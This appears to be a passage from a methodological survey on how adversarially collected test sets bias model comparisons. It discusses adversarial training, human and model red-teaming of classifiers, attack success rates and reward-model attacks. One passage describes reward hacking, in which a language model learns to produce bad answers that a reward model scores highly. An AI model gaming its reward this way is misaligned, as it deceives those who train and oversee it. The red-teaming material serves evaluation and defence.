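In *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker model altered images over several rounds to mislead models that answer questions about them. The attacker had learned from examples of adding an object to a picture, but it went on to find other kinds of alteration. Across several model families, models trained on the adversarial images generally did better than copies trained on clean images. On a visual test called VStar, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gained 7.56 points over the untrained model. The setup resembles that of the dynamic group in Wallace and colleagues' study, although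 a machine can produce new attacks far more cheaply than a crowd of writers.

Other studies compare a model only with its own earlier version. *Loyal Agents* (2026) is about training AI agents to protect the interests of the people they act for when the other side knows things they do not. It reports that adversarial training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.9% to 92.6% and did not lower its score on any of three other ordinary tests. This counts against the fear that adversarial training damages general ability, at least for one model and one training run. But no copy was trained for the same length of time on ordinary data, so the result can't show which method is better.

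Gains on adversarial tests can also shrink when the test is new. A *contrast set* consists of test examples altered slightly so that the right label changes, for instance from entailment to neutral. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) gives an NLI model's error rates on two such sets before and after adversarial training. Averaged over the six possible label changes, errors fell from 16.8% to 9.4% on the original contrast set, a reduction of 44%, and from 15.0% to 12.1% on a new one, a reduction of 20%. Some of what the model learned evidently applied only to the first set.

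In some applications, ordinary use is also an adversarial test. A *reward model* stands in for human judges by scoring a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. Some of those answers may be bad, a failure known as *reward hacking*. Training therefore acts as a search for the reward model's errors, even though nobody designed it as an attack.

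Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacker to find such answers by searching for ones that the target reward model rated highly and a second reward model rated poorly. They reasoned that an answer with such different ratings is unlike anything in the training data and probably bad. The attacks worked more than 80% of the time against leading reward models, some of which gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of these answers with better ones, added the pairs to the ordinary preference data, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attacker no longer succeeded.

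They then used the reward models to train language models. With the adversarially trained reward model, language models could train for three times as many steps before reward hacking began as with a conventional one, and they ended up performing better. The adversarial examples were added to ordinary data, as in the mixtures that worked for Bartolo and colleagues. The more important difference from question answering is that a reward model in normal use receives a stream of inputs selected for its errors, so a test made of such errors is close to its working conditions.

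## Designs that make comparisons fairer

Researchers can keep a single model's errors from deciding a comparison by having writers try to fool each model separately. They then compare how often the writers succeed or how long it takes them. Each model answers questions aimed at its own weaknesses, so it gets no advantage from making different mistakes than a model the writers targeted earlier.

### Comparing how hard each model is to fool

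Nie and colleagues say that a lower verified error rate on ANLI means a better model, provided the writers are equally good and the passages equally difficult. They interpret the number of attempts and the time per verified example in a similar way.

| Round | Verified error rate | Mean attempts | Limit on attempts | Mean time per verified example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BERT) | 18.3% | 3.4 | 5 | 199 s |
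| 2 (RoBERTa) | 8.1% | 6.4 | 10 | 355 s |
| 3 (RoBERTa) | 8.6% | 6.4 | 10 | 284 s |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 6.9% | 7.4 | 10 | 337 s |

Writers succeeded less than half as often against the second round's RoBERTa models as against BERT, so RoBERTa is clearly better by this measure, as it is on MNLI. But BERT scores higher than RoBERTa on the second-round test questions, which writers collected against RoBERTa.

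However, Nie and colleagues doubled the limit on attempts after the first round, raised the pay as the rounds got harder, and added new kinds of passage in the third. The higher limit alone could explain much of the rise in attempts. Suppose every attempt within a round has the same chance of fooling the model, 29.7% in the first and 16.6% in the second (the rates before checking). Writers would then average 2.8 attempts in the first round, with a limit of five, and 5.0 in the second, with a limit of ten. If the limit had stayed at five, the second-round average would be 3.6. A higher limit can also lower the model's error rate, because writers use the extra attempts on passages where they have already failed to fool it.

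AdversarialQA is better suited to this comparison because Bartolo and colleagues used the same protocol for all three adversaries. In each task, a writer tried to come up with as many as five questions that the model would answer incorrectly.

| Adversary | Writers' success rate | Questions that passed the human check | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 88.0% | 552 s |
| BERT | 47.1% | 85.4% | 722 s |
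| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 82.6% | 686 s |

The success rates rank the models in the same order as their accuracy on SQuAD. Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough verified rate of 52% for BiDAF, 40% for BERT and 36% for RoBERTa, so the check slightly widens RoBERTa's lead over BERT. But BERT does better on the questions collected against RoBERTa. Writers also took longer per task against BERT than against RoBERTa, which favours BERT. BiDAF may look a little worse than it should because every writer had practised against it during training.

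Kiela and colleagues made the same kind of measure central to Dynabench. At launch, their validated model error rate, defined much like ANLI's, was 33.2% for NLI, 33.7% for question answering, 35.0% for sentiment analysis and 43.9% for hate speech. They warn that the rates may not be comparable across tasks because the interfaces and models differ. The counting method seems to matter even within one task. The three ANLI rounds supply over 99% of Dynabench's NLI examples, but Nie and colleagues report a verified error rate of 9.5% for them, so the two papers probably counted differently.

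### Two experiments with better controls

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers that detect offensive messages. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would mark as safe. They could earn up to five points per session, with two tries for each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, as the researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that had fooled it.

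These scores slightly exaggerate the improvement, because from the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one. But Dinan and colleagues also recorded how both classifiers labeled every message. In the third round, the original labeled about 83% of the messages safe, and the newest about 19%. This comparison is fairer because both classifiers labeled the same messages and the writers were trying to fool both. If anything, it favored the original, because almost every message that fooled the newest classifier also fooled the original, so writers could concentrate on the newest.

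A later round shows how much the setting matters. The crowdworkers faced a classifier trained on all three earlier rounds, but now they wrote replies in a conversation instead of single messages. Their average score rose to 2.89, so someone comparing only the scores would conclude that the classifier had got worse.

The most careful comparison of effort comes from Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained four classifiers to reject any story continuation in which a character is injured. For each classifier after the baseline, they added a further kind of adversarial example to the training data but kept the total amount of data constant. Contractors then looked for injuries that a classifier would miss. Each day, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without saying which one it was. They divided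 the working time about equally among the four. Other people checked that each failure described an injury.

In a smaller experiment with the baseline and final classifiers, contractors using a tool that suggested word changes took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the baseline and 26 minutes in the final classifier. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. An ordinary test could not have shown this difference, because among about 100,000 unselected story snippets, each classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 that contained an injury.

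A classifier that rejected everything would never miss an injury, so time to failure is meaningful only if the models are about equally useful otherwise. The four classifiers here were, since each wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. The failures also became milder, which a count of failures would not show. The worst of ten sampled failures from the baseline implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten from the final classifier only hinted that a character's father had already died.

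The method works best for large differences and would be slow to separate two models that are close together on a leaderboard. If failures turn up at random at a steady rate, a doubling in the time needed to find one becomes clear after about 16 failures per model. A 10% difference takes about 850 failures per model, which at 20 minutes each is over 280 hours of work per model.

### What has to be equal

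Researchers who test the safety of chatbots have the same problem. They report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which testers get the model to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and the measurements are accurate.

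Unequal numbers of attempts violate the first condition. One published comparison gave success rates of 89% and 31% for two testing methods, but it used the best of 392 responses for the first method and a single response for the second. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. ANLI's change from five attempts to ten is a milder case of the same problem.

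Judges can violate the second condition even if they are equally accurate for every model. In an example from the same paper, two models each fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its good responses, but catches only 76% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good responses. In ANLI and AdversarialQA, the judges are the people who check the labels. If one model's apparent errors involve more debatable questions, the checkers' mistakes can change its verified error rate more than another model's.

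The attackers' skill matters too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a high success rate is of little use if attackers succeed just as often against safer models. If attackers succeed 90% of the time against a risky model and 10% against a safe one, one failed attempt by them is stronger evidence of safety than five failed attempts by attackers whose rates are 90% and 85%. When nearly every attack works, as in Dinan and colleagues' first round, a contest can hardly show that one model is worse than another. Weak attackers, on the other hand, can miss failures. Ziegler and colleagues found more serious failures in their classifiers than their contractors did, so the contractors' times don't show how a classifier would hold up against experts.

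Bowman and Dahl reject adversarial test sets as benchmarks but accept adversarial competitions, in which organisers compare how hard it is to collect valid examples against each of several systems. They suggest holding these periodically, with frequent testing on an ordinary benchmark in between. In practice, this is difficult because every model has to be available for people to question. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes an extension of Dynabench that meets this requirement by having developers upload their models instead of their scores. But a competition has to be repeated when a new model appears, preferably with the older models included, because the people writing examples will have changed or learned new tricks.

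### Using several adversaries

A fixed test set is easier to reuse, and its builders can make it less dependent on one model by collecting questions against several. Those models need to differ from one another. ANLI's RoBERTa copies differed only in their random seeds, and they still did worse than guessing on the questions collected against them. For a fourth round on Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues therefore used two models with different architectures as the target.

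"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" recommends collecting data against many architectures, each trained with several random seeds, if the data come to depend too heavily on the adversary. It says this is probably not a big problem yet, because ANLI's results are not dramatically different across models. That seems too optimistic, since RoBERTa's lead over BERT shrinks from 16.4 points in the first round, where BERT was the adversary, to less than one point in each of the later rounds, where RoBERTa was.

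Bartolo and colleagues' results show how mixing adversaries can affect a comparison. The table gives RoBERTa's lead over BERT in F1 points, with the third row calculated as the average of the first two.

| Questions collected against | Lead when trained on SQuAD only | Lead when trained on all data |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | −2.2 | −1.5 |
| BERT | +7.6 | +2.9 |
| RoBERTa and BERT equally | +2.7 | +0.7 |
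| BiDAF | +3.8 | +3.1 |

When the questions are mixed, RoBERTa scores higher in both columns, although a lead of 0.7 points is weak evidence that it is the better model. Mixing partly cancels out the handicaps because each model was the adversary for half the questions.

A test set drawn equally from two models' errors can be fair between those two but still favor a third. Suppose three models each answer 80% of a pool correctly, with independent errors, and the test set draws equally on the errors of the first two. Each of those two scores 0% on the half drawn from its own errors and 80% on the other half, or 40% overall. The third scores 80%, so it looks twice as good despite being equally accurate on the full pool. Kiela and colleagues concede that they cannot account for future models, but they hope that a varied group of reasonably good adversaries will come close enough.

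A stricter design compares two models only on questions collected against models unrelated to either, as in the BiDAF row. This removes the most predictable bias, but builders must record which adversary each question fooled and know which models are related. Those relationships are hard to establish for commercial models whose developers don't disclose how they trained them. The choice of adversary also still matters, since Phang and colleagues found that rankings changed even when they ignored each model's results on data filtered using that model. Careful builders would therefore report the ranking under each adversary, and users would trust only the differences that appear under all of them.

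Builders should also avoid panel screening, which keeps only the questions that every adversary gets wrong and so removes from the benchmark every skill that any one of the adversaries has.

### Restoring the questions the adversary got right

Another remedy is to restore the missing part of the test. The builders keep a random sample of the questions that the adversary answered correctly and test every model on those as well. If a is the adversary's accuracy on the original pool, u a model's accuracy on the questions the adversary got right, and s its accuracy on the ones the adversary got wrong, the model's accuracy on the whole pool is

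m = a × u + (1 − a) × s

In the worked example with 1,000 questions, the adversary's accuracy was 80%. Model 1 scored 95% on the questions the adversary got right and 40% on the rest, while model 2 scored 82.5% and 60%:

- Model 1: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84
- Model 2: 0.8 × 0.825 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.78

Model 2 led by 20 points on the adversarial questions alone. Reweighting restores the accuracies of 84% for model 1 and 78% for model 2. It also reduces the effect of bad labels. In the earlier example, 10% of the adversarial questions had wrong labels, but those questions count for only 2% of the reweighted score, the same as in the pool.

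Builders who include easy questions can still keep the advantage of a hard test by oversampling the hard ones. Suppose a newer model gets 99% of the questions the adversary answered correctly and 60% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 91.2%. A test with 500 questions of each kind estimates this about as precisely as an ordinary random test of 2,500 questions. The test needs few easy questions because the model's results on them hardly vary. For a weaker model such as model 2, which misses many easy questions, an even split is slightly less precise than a random test of the same size.

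This remedy takes little work for a filtered dataset because the discarded questions already exist, often with labels. The builders only have to publish a sample of them and say how they chose it. With AFLite, u would be the accuracy on the examples it removed, s the accuracy on the examples it kept, and a the share of examples it removed.

Reweighting a human-written set takes more work. The attempts that failed to fool ANLI's adversary models went into its training set unchecked. Anyone reweighting ANLI would have to verify a sample of these attempts and make sure that no model under comparison had trained on them. Even then, the sample would contain only questions that people wrote to fool the adversary.

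A sample from standard data collection can fill that gap. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing models on both adversarial and ordinary data, ideally data that arise naturally. They also recommend including every earlier round and any good fixed test set, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. Reporting the adversarial and ordinary scores separately is safer than combining them, because without a common pool there is no correct weight for each.

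### Estimating the difficulty of each question

*Item response theory* is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test takers' skill and the properties of each question together, from a record of who answered what correctly. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, apply it to people and models answering the same questions. In their version, a test taker with skill β correctly answers a question of difficulty θ with probability

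p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

The third quantity, γ, is the question's *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When skill is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73% if γ is 1 and 88% if γ is 2. If γ is 0, skill makes no difference.

Discrimination, or how well a question separates more skilled people from less skilled ones, helps identify faulty questions that can't be found from success rates alone. Sung and colleagues give the example of asking for "a capital of Georgia", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi. People might fail this question as often as a hard but clear one about who founded Tbilisi. But more skilled people are more likely to answer the clear question correctly, while success on the ambiguous one depends mostly on luck.

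Sung and colleagues combine these estimates into a score for each question, called AdvScore:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is the estimated chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above their group's average. δ measures how much the estimated chances differ among the most skilled people, and it lowers the score of questions that may be ambiguous. The bonus κ rises from 0 towards 1 as discrimination increases. A dataset's AdvScore is the average over its questions, and a negative value means models do better on the questions than people do.

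They used the score to assess AdvQA, their own set of trivia questions, along with three older sets. Writers produced 399 questions while seeing several small models' answers, and 182 remained after experts edited them and trivia players commented. Eight teams of trivia experts, 165 crowdworkers and ten models answered them.

| Dataset | AdvScore | Human advantage (μ) | Disagreement (δ) | Discrimination bonus (κ) |
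|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

AdvQA has the largest human advantage and high discrimination. Bamboogle's questions discriminate just as well, so they may still be useful for ranking models even though they are now easier for models than for people. The score also shows how adversarial a dataset remains over time. TrickMe was the most adversarial dataset in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, and AdvQA's score fell least.

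These results support AdvScore as a way to find worn-out datasets and bad questions, but they don't show that it removes bias against the adversary. Item response theory infers skill from the questions it is given. Given only the 200 adversarial questions in the worked example, it would generally rate model 2, which got 60% right, above model 1, which got 40%. It could detect the bias only if the data included other questions, such as a sample the adversary answered correctly. Even then, a method that gives each model a single ability score can't fully describe two models with different strengths.

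AdvQA's lead over the other datasets is also unsurprising, since the organisers offered prizes to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores. The main drawback is that every question needs answers from many human test takers, including experts, which Sung and colleagues name as a limitation.

### Leaving models out of the selection

Bowman would drop the adversary model and build test sets "the hard, slow, boring way". Researchers would decide which kinds of language a task should cover, hire careful workers to write a representative sample, and have other people check it thoroughly. Experts could advise during collection to make sure the examples isolate the right skills. This addresses the source of the bias because no model's errors influence which questions enter the set.

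Bowman argues that these sets can be small. Most of a model's training now happens before it reaches a benchmark, so the benchmark no longer needs a large training set. Developers also spend less effort tuning a model's settings, which makes a small test set safer to use.

The cost of a dataset depends heavily on its size. Bowman and Dahl estimate that an NLI example takes at least a minute to write and 45 seconds to label. At $15 an hour, 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, while 3,000 examples labeled the same way would cost about $6,400. Bowman and Dahl call their time estimates very optimistic, but many research groups can afford the smaller set even at several times that price.

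Collecting ten labels per example also helps with questions on which people disagree. Benchmark builders can discard those questions, accept more than one answer, or ask models to predict what share of people will give each answer. Bowman and Dahl warn against having experts write all the examples, because experts tend to concentrate on the problems their field already studies.

Bowman still sees a use for adversarial collection in planning a benchmark, where it can reveal which kinds of language to test. He also suggests using people as the adversary, as in *QuALITY* (2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Some workers answer under time pressure, and others with no time limit. A question that hurried readers miss and unhurried readers get right is probably clear but hard to answer by skimming.

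This design depends on reliable workers, because a careless mistake could make an easy question look difficult. To qualify, candidates read a passage of about 3,000 words, answered ten questions and judged the quality of each question. Two of the ten were deliberately ambiguous, to test whether candidates would notice. Of the 148 people who completed the task, 45 passed.

Selecting questions that hurried people get wrong is still a kind of adversarial selection, so a model that makes the same mistakes as a hurried reader will lose points. That seems acceptable, since the test is meant to penalise skimming and no model on the leaderboard is a copy of the adversary. But comparing models with hurried readers on those questions would be unfair to the readers, just as other adversarial sets are unfair to their adversaries.

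### Whether ordinary test sets wear out sooner

The main objection to Bowman's approach is that questions chosen without a model may be too easy. Bowman and Dahl's own account of SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, supports this. SuperGLUE's organisers invited researchers to submit datasets in 2019 but had to leave most of them out because BERT already matched or beat the majority vote of crowdworkers on them. By 2021, models had effectively saturated the eight tasks that remained.

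An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. Kiela and colleagues argue that the extra cost could be a bargain if adversarial sets stay useful for longer. They present this as a bet, and they expect the cost to rise as models become harder to fool.

The evidence that adversarially collected benchmarks last longer is mixed. ANLI still separated large language models in 2024, but SWAG and Humanity's Last Exam each lost much of their difficulty in under two years, and FM2 became easier for models than for people within about a year. A benchmark that is hard for current models may not be hard for later ones, whether or not a model helped choose its questions.

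Careful writers can also make questions hard without consulting a model, for example by requiring several steps of reasoning or close reading of a long text. If such a set saturates quickly, its builders can collect a new one the same way, and the new set will be no more biased against any particular model than the old one.
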